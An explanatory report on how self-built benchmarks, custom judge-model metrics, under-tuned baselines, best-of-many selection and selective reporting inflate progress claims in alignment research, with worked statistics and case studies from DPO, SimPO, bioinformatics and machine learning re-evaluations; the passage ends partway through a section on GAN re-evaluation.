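# How self-built benchmarks and custom metrics distort progress claims in alignment research

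## How does a paper turn a benchmark score into a claim of progress?

Alignment research develops methods for making AI systems, currently mostly large language models, behave as people intend. A typical paper in the field proposes a training method and reports that it beats an older one on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Usually the same team designs the method, picks or builds the benchmark, sets the scoring rule and runs the older method for comparison. *questionable practices ml*, a catalogue of 44 ways machine learning results can mislead, names this arrangement as a root cause of inflated results, because designers of an algorithm have to vouch for their own results and the publication process usually blocks negative ones.

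*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces AI benchmarks to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had funded researchers who promised machine translation and computer vision within a few years and did not deliver. In the late 1980s, DARPA adopted the Common Task Framework, partly to check such promises. Researchers all built their systems on the same public data, and the systems were scored on held-out data the researchers had not seen. A modern benchmark still has those parts, along with a public leaderboard and a metric that turns answers into a number. Beating the best earlier score has become the "iron rule" of machine learning, the main way to justify a new algorithm.

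*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato et al., 2025) defines a benchmark as test datasets together with metrics, "typically chosen by a community of researchers as a shared framework". A team that builds a benchmark to judge its own method chooses the datasets and metrics without that community.

### The method

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), for example, presented its method, DPO, as a simpler way to train a language model on human preferences.

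A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example answers. Preference optimization usually follows and uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer. It then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with an algorithm called PPO, with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model.

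DPO skips the reward model. The RLHF problem has an exact solution, in which the ideal model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned that equation round to express the reward through the model's own probabilities. The rescaling term is too expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one compares them. What remains is the DPO loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

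$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer ("winner") and $y_l$ the other one ("loser").
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$; $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights.
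- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage, normally the SFT model.
- $h(y)$ is the log-ratio of those two probabilities. It is positive when training has made answer $y$ more likely and negative when training has made it less likely.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference. A large value keeps it close.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
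- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

In this example, $\beta = 0.1$ and the pair is a good and a poor summary of the same forum post. We use log-probabilities because the probabilities of whole texts are tiny. The reference model gives the good summary a log-probability of −42 and the poor one −40. Before training, the model being trained is identical to the reference, so both log-ratios are 0, $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, and the loss is 0.693. After some training, it gives −40 and −45. The good summary has gained 2 relative to the reference and the poor one has lost 5. $\beta$ scales the difference of 7 to 0.7, $\sigma(0.7) = 0.668$, and the loss drops to 0.403.

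Suppose training had produced −43 and −48 instead. The good summary's log-probability would have fallen by 1 and the poor one's by 8, so the difference would again be 7 and the loss 0.403, even though the model had become less likely to write the good summary. In *Lecture 6* of a course on these methods, Lambert warns that the loss depends only on the margin between the two answers. A low loss is therefore poor evidence that a model's answers have improved, and a team needs a separate test for that.

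### From the test to the abstract

In one test, Rafailov and colleagues used Reddit posts paired with human-written summaries. They trained two versions of the same SFT model, one with DPO and one with PPO. PPO was the baseline, meaning the existing method that the new one had to beat. Both versions then summarized posts from the test portion of the dataset.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" scored summaries with a judge model, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. The judge, GPT-4, saw a model's summary next to the human-written one and chose between them. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. DPO's win rate was about 61% and PPO's about 57% at a sampling temperature of zero, the best setting for PPO. Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model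 picks its words. In the abstract, this result became the claim that DPO "matches or improves response quality in summarization and single-turn dialogue".

The score measures how often GPT-4, given a particular instruction, preferred certain summaries of Reddit posts, but the claim drawn from it is about quality. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a score supports a broader conclusion only together with further assumptions, which researchers should state and test. A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is said to measure. Rafailov and colleagues checked some of their assumptions. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%. They also asked people to judge summaries, and people agreed with GPT-4 about as often as with each other.

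The same human study shows that the judge's instructions can change which method wins. In a direct comparison with summaries from the PPO baseline, GPT-4 preferred DPO's 47% of the time when asked only which summary better covered the important information, and 54% of the time when also asked which was more concise. Human raters preferred DPO's 58% of the time. The DPO team used the second prompt for its main results because it matched human judgments better overall. That choice seems reasonable, but the team made it for its own method after comparing both versions.

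Judge models also have their own biases. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that all the judges it tested showed a strong position bias, and most favoured the answer that came first. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still finds order effects in recent judges that handle images and text, along with a preference for wordier answers.

### What one team controls

A team that tests its method on its own benchmark chooses the test items, the metric, the judge model, the baseline, how carefully to tune that baseline, and which results to report.

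A gain is the difference between a method's score and a baseline's, so a weak baseline makes the gain larger. In their dialogue test, Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned base model. They replaced it with what they called a rough proxy for PPO, sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. This comparison doesn't show how a well-tuned PPO model would have done on that task.

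Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) are unusually open about tuning in *SimPO*, a later paper on one of DPO's many variants. They wrote that earlier work may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported baselines below their best. They tuned every method they compared over the same four learning rates, but equal treatment is hard to define. They searched three values of DPO's one other setting, $\beta$, and twelve combinations of SimPO's two, so SimPO had more chances to land on a good configuration.

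What a paper prints in its abstract is a choice as well. Meng and colleagues announced there that SimPO's lead over DPO reached 7.5 points on Arena-Hard and 6.4 on AlpacaEval 2, two public sets of chat prompts with a judge model. They had trained four starting models and also ran a third benchmark, MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10. Subtracting DPO's scores from SimPO's in their results gives:

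| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 (points) | Arena-Hard (points) | MT-Bench (rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 6.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 5.3 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | 3.8 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 4.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

SimPO's average lead over DPO is about 5 points on each of the first two benchmarks. On MT-Bench it has no average lead, and with the newer GPT-4 Turbo as judge the lead is at most 0.3. Meng and colleagues attribute this to MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions and separates methods poorly. They may well be right. The paper reports all the numbers, but its abstract gives the largest of the four leads on each of the first two benchmarks, and more people read abstracts than tables. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of the field, ask why SimPO outperforms DPO, as if it were settled that it does. Yet Gorbatovski,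 Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, found that such advantages often disappear when the methods are tuned in the same way.

All of this can happen without bad faith. *Questionable practices ml* marks many of its 44 entries as plausibly accidental, including under-tuned baselines and the choice of easier benchmarks, and does not estimate how common any of them is.

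### Three ways to choose a test

When people say that authors "choose their own benchmark," they can mean any of three situations, and an outsider has different ways to check the result in each.

**Researchers build their own benchmark.** Rafailov and colleagues did this in a test where models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The review openings were public, but the team used a sentiment classifier to label the training pairs and then treated its output as the true reward when scoring the results. Knowing the true reward lets researchers measure exactly how well each method optimizes it. But a self-built benchmark has no earlier scores, so they must produce every baseline figure themselves.

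A team may choose a public benchmark and follow its rules, as Meng and colleagues did with three chat benchmarks. Other teams' published scores are then comparable, at least in principle, and a reader can notice if a baseline does worse in this team's paper than elsewhere. The team still decides which benchmarks to run.

**Some papers keep a public test but change its metric.** In the Reddit test, the posts and human summaries were public, but the scoring rule was GPT-4 with a prompt the team had written. This custom metric is easy to miss because the dataset's name stays the same. Gorbatovski and colleagues later ran the Reddit task with a newer judge, GPT-4o, on 500 posts and with a different base model, so their win rates can't sensibly be compared with the 61% from 2023.

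### How much of a gap is chance

A benchmark contains a finite sample of questions, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of that chance error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for questions that a model gets either right or wrong, where $p$ is the share it gets right and $n$ the number of questions:

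$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 50% on 164 questions has a standard error of about 4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to each side, so the score is compatible with a true value from 42% to 58%.

A claim of progress rests on the difference between two scores, both of which contain error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$. Each model would then need to answer about 1,160 prompts for a gap like 61% against 57% to be significant at the usual 95% level. Comparing the models question by question generally requires fewer prompts, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. SimPO's results can be checked roughly by treating each of Arena-Hard's 500 prompts as a plain win or loss. Its largest lead over DPO, 7.5 points, is then about three standard errors,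 which is hard to attribute to the sample of prompts. Its smallest lead, 1.2 points, is less than half a standard error.

The simple formula for standard error can make a score look more precise than it is, because it treats questions as independent even when several concern the same passage. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times what the simple formula gave. Miller also notes the custom of printing the highest score in bold without testing whether its lead is statistically significant.

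### Shrinkage

An independent evaluation is a measurement by people who did not propose the method and gain nothing from its winning. Shrinkage is the share of the reported gain that disappears under it:

$$\text{shrinkage} = 1 - \frac{\text{independent gain}}{\text{reported gain}}$$

If a paper reports a gain of 6 points over its baseline and an independent team finds 1.5, the shrinkage is 1 − 1.5/6 = 0.75, or 75%. A shrinkage of 0% means the team found the full gain, and 100% means it found no gain. A figure above 100% means the new method did worse than the baseline, and a negative figure means the team found a larger gain than the paper reported.

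The division makes sense only if both gains use the same metric and the same baseline method. Measured against human-written summaries, for example, DPO led PPO by 4 points (61% to 57%). When human raters compared the two directly, they preferred DPO 58% of the time, which is 8 points above an even split. Dividing 8 by 4 would give a shrinkage of minus 100%, as though the gain had doubled, but the judge and the reference answer had both changed. The baseline method can still be tuned differently in each comparison. If the second team gets more out of DPO than the first did and the new method's lead narrows, shrinkage should include that effect.

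Chance error in the independent gain also makes the shrinkage uncertain. If the independent gain of 1.5 points has a standard error of 1.5, its 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 4.4 points. Even if the reported gain of 6 points is treated as exact, the corresponding interval for the shrinkage runs from 26% to 124%.

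## Why does choosing your own test inflate the result, even without bad faith?

A team can report every number correctly and still overstate its gain. The choices it makes along the way, such as which data to test on and when to stop experimenting, are usually called researcher degrees of freedom. Teams tend to reconsider these choices when the new method looks bad and keep them when it looks good.

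Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, think researchers rarely mean to deceive. People read ambiguous evidence in their own favour and are good at finding sensible reasons for what they hoped to do anyway. One attempt can be enough to inflate the result. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, describe data analysis as a tree of decisions in which every path leads to its own result. A team that looks at its data and then follows a single path may feel it never searched for a favourable result, although different data would have sent it down another path.

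### Picking the best of several

Suppose a team trains ten variants of a method and all ten are equally good, with a true score of 50%. It scores each on a benchmark with a standard error of 1.2 points, roughly what 1,700 questions give. The measured scores scatter around 50, and the team keeps the variant with the highest. On average, the highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations above the centre, so the chosen variant appears to score 51.85:

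$$\text{expected inflation} = m_N \times \mathrm{SE} = 1.54 \times 1.2 \approx 1.85 \text{ points}$$

Here $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The team made no mistake in this example. It ran each test once and reported what it measured, but the winning variant is the one that was luckiest with the questions, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

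The inflation is largest when all ten variants are equally good. If some are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real, and *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that real differences can only reduce the bias. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) multiplies the inflation by $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If that share is one half, the inflation falls from 1.85 points to 1.3.

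The calculation also assumes independent errors, which variants scored on the same prompts don't have. If the benchmark happens to contain many questions that suit the base model, all ten variants score too high together, and none gains on the others. Only the part of the error that differs between variants can decide which one wins. If the scores of any two variants have a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation is

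$$m_N \times \mathrm{SE} \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Such correlations can be high. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, trained ten DPO variants of one base model and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K, which are standard tests of knowledge and maths. The median correlation between two variants' scores was 0.81, which they attribute to how little preference optimization changes a model. A correlation of that size cuts the 1.85 points to about 0.8. Families of SFT variants had median correlations from 0.42 to 0.58, which would leave 1.2 to 1.4 points.

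| Equally good variants | $m_N$ | Inflation, independent errors (points) | Inflation, correlation 0.81 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.85 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

Going from one variant to ten inflates the result more than going from ten to a hundred. An inflation of 0.8 points is smaller than the standard error of 1.2, but it always favours the method the team was selecting for. On a test with 500 prompts, the size of Arena-Hard, the standard error is about 2.2 points. The best of ten equally good variants then gains 3.4 points if their errors are independent, or 1.5 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.81.

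How much the correlation helps depends on what counts as another possible test. In one model family, Yang and Chen got a correlation of 0.46 when they simulated redrawing individual questions and 0.92 when they simulated redrawing whole MMLU subjects.

Before one release, Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and released the best. Yang and Chen calculate that a claim based on 27 correlated variants needs the same margin as one based on 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on the correlation. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 Arena points. The highest score can also rise because one variant really is better. The paper's experiments on the live site are therefore stronger evidence of inflation, since submitting several copies could help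 even when the underlying models were identical.

The same thing happens with prompts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, searched for good prompts for eleven models on university-level maths and law questions. When they chose the best prompt and scored it on the same questions, the score was on average 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than when they chose the prompt on some of the questions and scored it on the rest.

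### Picking the metric and the data sets

A team can also fool itself with one model and several metrics. Suppose a new method is no better than the baseline, and the team compares them on five independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of showing a false win. The chance of at least one false win is $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%. (An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level splits its errors evenly between false wins and false losses, so the chance is then 12%.) Metrics that use the same answers tend to agree, which lowers the chance further. But a team that sees one win among five metrics can usually find a reason why that metric matters most.

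The choice of data sets can inflate a result more than the choice of metrics, because methods often perform very differently on different data. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ran thirteen forecasting methods on a broad collection of standard data sets, then checked how each method could rank if a paper reported only some of the data sets. With four well-chosen data sets, a typical number in that field, 46% of the methods could rank first and 77% could rank in the top three. With six, 77% could still rank in the top three.

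*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper on a public collection of time series, includes a deliberately silly example of a "new method" that discards the first quarter of every series before comparing it with others. The method clearly beats the baseline on twenty hand-picked data sets, but not on the full archive. A reader who saw only the twenty couldn't tell whether the team chose them before or after seeing the results.

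### Tuning your own method harder

A team knows its own method best and cares most about it. The preprint of *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences* (Boulesteix and Eugster, 2012) gives the example of a bug that makes a method perform slightly worse than it should. Researchers tend to accept the result if the method is a rival's, but keep looking until they find the bug if the method is their own.

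Trying more settings tends to raise a method's best score even when all the settings are equally good. Suppose a team tries twelve settings of its own method and three of the baseline, all equally good, and uses the test itself to pick the best of each. (SimPO and DPO were searched over twelve and three settings, respectively, not counting the learning rate.) If the errors are independent, with a standard error of 1.2 points, the selected scores overstate the new method by 1.96 points on average and the baseline by 1.02, so the new method leads by 0.94.

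Settings usually do matter, and then the effect can be much larger. Several papers had claimed that new optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training, were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) took a common recipe for AdamW, tuned only its learning rate and made it up to twice as fast on a small model, a gain as large as most of the claimed advantages. When they tuned everything carefully, the new optimizers were at most 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and only about 1.1 times as fast on the largest models they tried.

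Giving every method the same settings isn't fair either. The optimizer Lion worked best with a weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small) of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1. A researcher who uses one value for both favors one optimizer, probably without noticing.

### Building the test and the method from one idea

A team might think flattery in chatbots mostly means abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. It might train a model to stand by its answers, then build a benchmark that measures how often the model keeps a correct answer after a user objects. A model that never changes its answer would score 100%, even if it also kept its wrong answers when users objected. The team would have left out the cases where its idea fails, because it used the same idea to decide which cases to write.

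The film-review test in the DPO paper had a milder form of this overlap between training and scoring, since the same classifier labelled the training pairs and scored the results. The overlap becomes a problem when readers treat success on such a test as evidence about human preferences.

A method can also become tuned to a public benchmark, which Boulesteix and Eugster call probably the subtlest source of inflation. Researchers develop a method by trial and error on the data sets they have at hand, then report its results on those same data sets, even though the older methods were not tuned to them in the same way. A 2022 cross-design experiment looked for this effect by testing new methods under the study designs of other papers.

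In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how much reusing a test inflates the score when a program makes the development choices. A language model rewrote its own instructions over many rounds. In each round it proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instructions on a fixed set of test items. The final score exceeded the model's accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. After the first successful rewrite, most proposals made the model worse. Because a program chose the rewrites, rather than a researcher who might benefit from a higher score, the procedure alone is enough to produce the inflation.

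### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose two methods are equally good, and a team compares them on 200 prompts. It finds no significant difference, adds another 200 prompts and tests again on all 400. If it continues this way for up to five tests at the 5% level, the chance of finding a significant difference at some point is about 14%. With up to ten tests, it is about 19%. Pawel and colleagues list such optional stopping among the practices that bias a comparison. A careful team might do it because more data is normally a good thing, but here the team adds data only when the result is disappointing.

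Researchers also choose when during training to compare methods. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can flip during a training run, sometimes more than once. A team that compares them at an intermediate checkpoint can therefore report a different winner than a team that waits until the end.

### Leaving out what failed

To show how these practices add up, Pawel and colleagues invented a prediction method called AINET. It modifies the elastic net, an established regression method, in a way that sounds plausible, but they had no reason to expect it to improve predictions on their data. In a preregistered simulation study, AINET performed virtually the same as the elastic net and no better than ordinary logistic regression, as expected.

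The researchers then cheated on purpose. They changed the simulated data so that few variables mattered and one had a nonlinear effect, and AINET now beat logistic regression under some conditions. The elastic net still performed about as well as AINET, so they removed it from the comparison. They could have justified this by saying that the remaining methods already covered simple, flexible and similar approaches. Finally, they reported only the conditions with few cases per variable, where AINET looked best, and could have plausibly explained the omission by citing the journal's wish for brevity. A reader of the final version would have seen a new method that beat its established rivals.

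Leaving out benchmarks can create a lead even if a team changes nothing else. Suppose two equally good methods are compared on several benchmarks, and each score has an independent standard error of 1.2 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of 1.7. By chance, the new method will lead on about half of the benchmarks, by an average of 1.35 points. If the paper shows only that half, it reports a consistent improvement. Bell and Kampman cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting, and they suggest running the same survey in machine learning.

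Selective publication can inflate results even when every team is scrupulous. Boulesteix and Eugster imagine ten teams with the same promising idea, which doesn't work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. One gets a false positive, and one adjusts the method until it wins. The only two published papers then support the idea. Even if no team adjusts its method, ten independent teams, each with a 5% false-positive rate, have a 40% chance of producing at least one false win.

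A method that is worse than the baseline can pass the same filter. Suppose it trails by 1.2 points, the measured difference has a standard error of 1.2, and teams publish only if they measure a lead. About 16% of teams will measure one. Their published results will overstate the method by 1.83 points on average, according to a formula that Hu and Tang use for accepted changes, so a true deficit of 1.2 points becomes an average reported lead of about 0.6.

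### How far a ranking can move

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured how much freedom ordinary choices leave. They started from an existing comparison of 13 methods that predict how long cancer patients survive, on 18 data sets. They left the methods and their results on each data set as they were and varied four choices:

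- **Data sets:** all 18, or one of eight subsets of 8 to 10, such as those with many patients or those with few.
- **Metric:** the integrated Brier score, which checks predicted survival probabilities, or the C-index, which checks whether a method ranks patients correctly by risk.
- **Missing results:** four ways to fill the gap when a method fails to produce a result.
- **Overall ranking:** by mean score, median score, mean rank or number of data sets won.

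This gave $9 \times 2 \times 4 \times 4 = 288$ rankings, each of which a researcher could have defended in a paper. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one of them, and another four came second at best. The remaining method, Kaplan-Meier, uses no information about the individual patient but still ranked as high as third. Ten methods also came last or tied for last at least once.

Nießl and colleagues also simulated a more believable procedure, since no honest researcher would try all 288 combinations. They took one method at a time, started with the original study's choices and went through the four decisions in order, keeping whichever option gave that method the best rank. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank across all 288 combinations, and three more came within one place of it. Eleven of the 13 needed no more than two changes.

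The choices of metric and data sets changed the rankings most. The methods for handling missing results and combining scores usually mattered less, though switching from the mean to the median produced the largest single jump. Rankings also varied more when they used fewer data sets.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for a typical alignment paper. Many of the 13 methods performed almost equally well, so a small change in score could move a method several places, and ranks don't show how small the change was. Some methods were also much more robust than others. One that used only clinical data came first or second in about half of the combinations, while a few others rarely did. Nießl and colleagues warn against generalizing from this one example, but it does show that a first place can mean very little when the competitors are close, as they are on many language model leaderboards.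 Yang and Chen found that only three of 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard were statistically significant, even before any correction for selection.

### Inflation by chance and inflation by design

Repeating the test on new questions removes only some of this inflation. A reported lead of 5.85 points might consist of a real lead of 2 points, 1.85 points from picking the best of ten variants, and 2 points from a badly tuned baseline. If another team tests the chosen variant and the same baseline on new questions of the same kind, it will find a lead of 4 points on average, 32% less than reported, because the luck of the original sample doesn't carry over. Further repetitions would still average about 4 points because they use the same badly tuned baseline. The lead falls to 2 points, 66% less than reported, only when somebody tunes the baseline properly.

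Even the part of the inflation that comes from chance survives some kinds of repetition. Running the same models on the same questions again averages out the randomness in their answers, but it keeps the questions that happened to suit the winner. A team needs new questions to remove that advantage and new training runs to average out luck in training. None of this fixes the flattery benchmark, which will reward a stubborn model however often the team reruns it and however many more questions of the same kind the team writes.

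A larger test can even make inflation from design choices more convincing. With ten times as many questions, the 1.85 points from selection shrink to about 0.6, but the 2 points from the baseline remain, and the error bars around the lead narrow.

Picking data sets can cause both kinds of inflation. If a method won on four data sets by luck, its lead will vanish on fresh data from the same sources. If it really suits those four, its lead will hold up on fresh data, and the claim is wrong only about the data sets the team left out. Roque and colleagues found that Informer, a forecasting method, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the data set, yet a paper could have presented it as the best by choosing five favourable data sets.

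## How much do reported gains shrink in other computational fields?

Much of the direct evidence comes from bioinformatics, where many teams publish rival methods for the same task. Some researchers there counted how often authors report that their own method performed best, and others checked whether those results held up in later papers. Machine learning researchers have also re-evaluated reported gains. These studies measure different things, from the share of comparisons won to points on a maths test, so averaging them into one rate of shrinkage would make no sense.

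### How often do authors' own methods win?

In 2013, Boulesteix and Eugster, joined by Sabine Lauer, published their plea for neutral comparisons as a full paper and added a survey. They screened about 5,100 articles published in seven journals from 2010 to 2012 for work on supervised classification, in which a program learns from labelled cases to sort new ones into categories. Of the 55 articles they found that compared at least two methods on real data, 43 presented a new method and 12 only compared existing ones.

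None of the 43 papers concluded that its new method was worse than existing ones. Five of the 12 pure comparisons named no clear winner. The claims for new methods were often modest, though. About a third of the 43 papers claimed that their method was more accurate in general. Another third claimed similar accuracy with some other advantage, such as speed, and the rest claimed only that the method was competitive with existing ones. The three surveyors admit that this sorting was subjective.

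We can't tell from the survey how much the gains were inflated, because nobody reran the methods. Selective publication alone could have produced the same pattern.

In *The self‐assessment trap*, Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011) surveyed 57 computational systems biology papers whose authors assessed their own methods. They found none that presented a method as good but not the best. They partly blamed journals, which require authors to compare their method with others and so make them "judge, jury and executioner".

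Norel and colleagues also noticed that most papers claiming the best performance used only one or two metrics. In papers that used more, most methods were not the best on every metric. They take this as evidence of selective reporting, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because leading on every metric gets harder with each one added. A method with an independent 80% chance of leading on each metric has a 64% chance of leading on both of two metrics and a 33% chance on all of five.

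Self-assessments still contain some useful information. The Simply Statistics blog post *The self-assessment trap* (2011) describes a genomics meeting where every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and the same rival, Bowtie, second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best. The speakers had much less stake in the order of the rivals than in their own program's rank, so their rankings of the rivals were more believable. Boulesteix and Eugster discuss reading papers this way and warn that authors may have given all the rivals too little attention.

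### The same comparison in later papers

Boulesteix and Eugster define a neutral comparison study by three conditions:

- Its main purpose is the comparison, and it does not introduce a new method.
- Its authors are reasonably neutral. Someone who published one of the methods six months earlier is less neutral than someone who has used several of them as a consultant.
- The authors choose the metrics, methods and data sets in a rational way.

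This is stricter than an independent evaluation, because a team that re-tests an older method B against its own new method C benefits only if B loses.

*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) examines methods for cleaning up raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks at about 450,000 places in human DNA. From 27 studies, it collects pairs of methods, an older A and a newer B. The paper introducing B had to compare it with A, and at least one later paper, by people who had developed neither, had to compare them again. The later paper could introduce its own method C, since its authors had no obvious reason to favor either A or B.

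They then counted how often the newer method in a pair beat the older one, counting ties as half a win. They did this once using the papers' overall rankings and once using the separate analyses within papers.

| Unit of comparison | Newer method ahead in the paper that introduced it | Newer method ahead in later papers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Analyses within papers | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

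If new methods were no better than old ones, they would win half the time. In later papers they won more often than that, so the field made progress, but much less than the introducing papers suggest. For whole papers, their lead over an even split fell from 44.7 to 14.3 percentage points, a drop of about two thirds. The separate analyses show a drop of about the same proportion.

Buchka and colleagues recorded only which method won, so their result doesn't measure shrinkage in this report's sense. If method B beat method A by five points in B's own paper and by a tenth of a point in a later comparison, both count as wins. The sample is also small and covers one narrow task. The person who extracted the results knew which papers had introduced the methods and expected those papers to be optimistic. Some of the graphs he read were ambiguous, and the comparisons overlap too much for ordinary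 confidence intervals.

### Swapping the tests

A method could lose its lead because its authors chose a favourable test, or because later authors ran it badly. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, tried to find out with a cross-design experiment. They took two methods for the same task and tested each on the design that the other's authors had used. A design here means the data sets, the competing methods and the metrics. They did this for two tasks, so the experiment covers four methods:

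1. They looked for papers that introduced a method and came with public code that reproduced the results. Most candidates failed this requirement, and the team stopped searching once it had two papers for each task.
2. They ran the original code to see whether they got the published results. The numbers rarely matched exactly, but all four methods again did well on their own designs.
3. They moved each method to the other design. To avoid favouring a method, they fixed its settings before they saw any results.
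4. They swapped the parts of the design one at a time, to see which part mattered most.

The first task was to sort cancer patients into groups using several kinds of molecular data. A good method finds groups that differ in how long patients survive. The PINSPlus paper tested its method on 34 data sets against three competitors. PINSPlus found significant survival differences in 25 of the data sets, and in 21 of those it had the strongest result of any method. The NEMO paper used ten data sets and nine competitors, seven of which Nießl and colleagues could run.

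PINSPlus dropped to sixth of eight methods on NEMO's design when ranked by the average strength of its survival results, and it was among the three worst by the number of data sets with a significant difference. NEMO stayed ahead of the competitors on PINSPlus's design, although it found significant differences in only 16 of the 34 data sets, compared with 25 for PINSPlus.

Most of the difference came from the data. This surprised Nießl and colleagues, because both teams had drawn on the same public cancer archive, and all ten of NEMO's cancer types were among PINSPlus's 34. PINSPlus had reported significant differences for nine of those ten. But the teams had prepared the data differently. For one lung cancer, the PINSPlus data covered 110 patients and the NEMO data 341. For one kind of measurement, the NEMO data included only the 5,000 most variable, while the PINSPlus data had tens or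 hundreds of thousands. A reader who saw the same archive and cancer types in both papers would probably have assumed that the tests were nearly the same.

The second task was to find genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another, using simulated data. Both papers scored methods by AUC, which is 1 when a method perfectly separates the relevant genes from the rest and 0.5 when it guesses. SFMEB came first in 13 of the 15 settings simulated in its own paper. It came last in 17 of the other paper's 24 settings, though it clearly won five of the remaining seven. Its rival MBCdeg came last in 10 of SFMEB's 15 settings. Here too, changing the data mattered far more than changing the competing methods.

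Three of the four methods did worse on the other paper's design. Nießl and colleagues do not accuse anyone of rigging a test, and an error in the SFMEB paper suggests that at least some of the researchers weren't trying to. The paper miscalculated the AUC in a way that favored SFMEB's competitors. With the error fixed, SFMEB won more clearly than the paper had claimed.

Some of the decline may come from a mismatch between the method and the test. SFMEB's claimed advantage is that it works without normalization, a step that puts samples on a common scale and can go wrong. The original study simulated data on which normalization is risky, while the other team's design did little to test this advantage. The claim that SFMEB is better when normalization is unreliable could therefore be right, even though the broader claim that it is better in general is wrong.

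The NEMO paper took most of its study design from a benchmark that the same team had published before they had NEMO to promote. That may be why NEMO held up best, but this is only a guess, because the comparison covered just four methods and tested each under one new design.

### Re-evaluations in machine learning

A well-known early re-evaluation tested generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pair a neural network that produces images with one that tries to tell them from real ones. Researchers had proposed many variants since 2014, usually claiming an improvement. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven of them on four image collections, using nearly the same network architecture for all. For each variant and collection, they tried 100 random combinations of settings, then trained the best one 50 more times to see how much the result varied.

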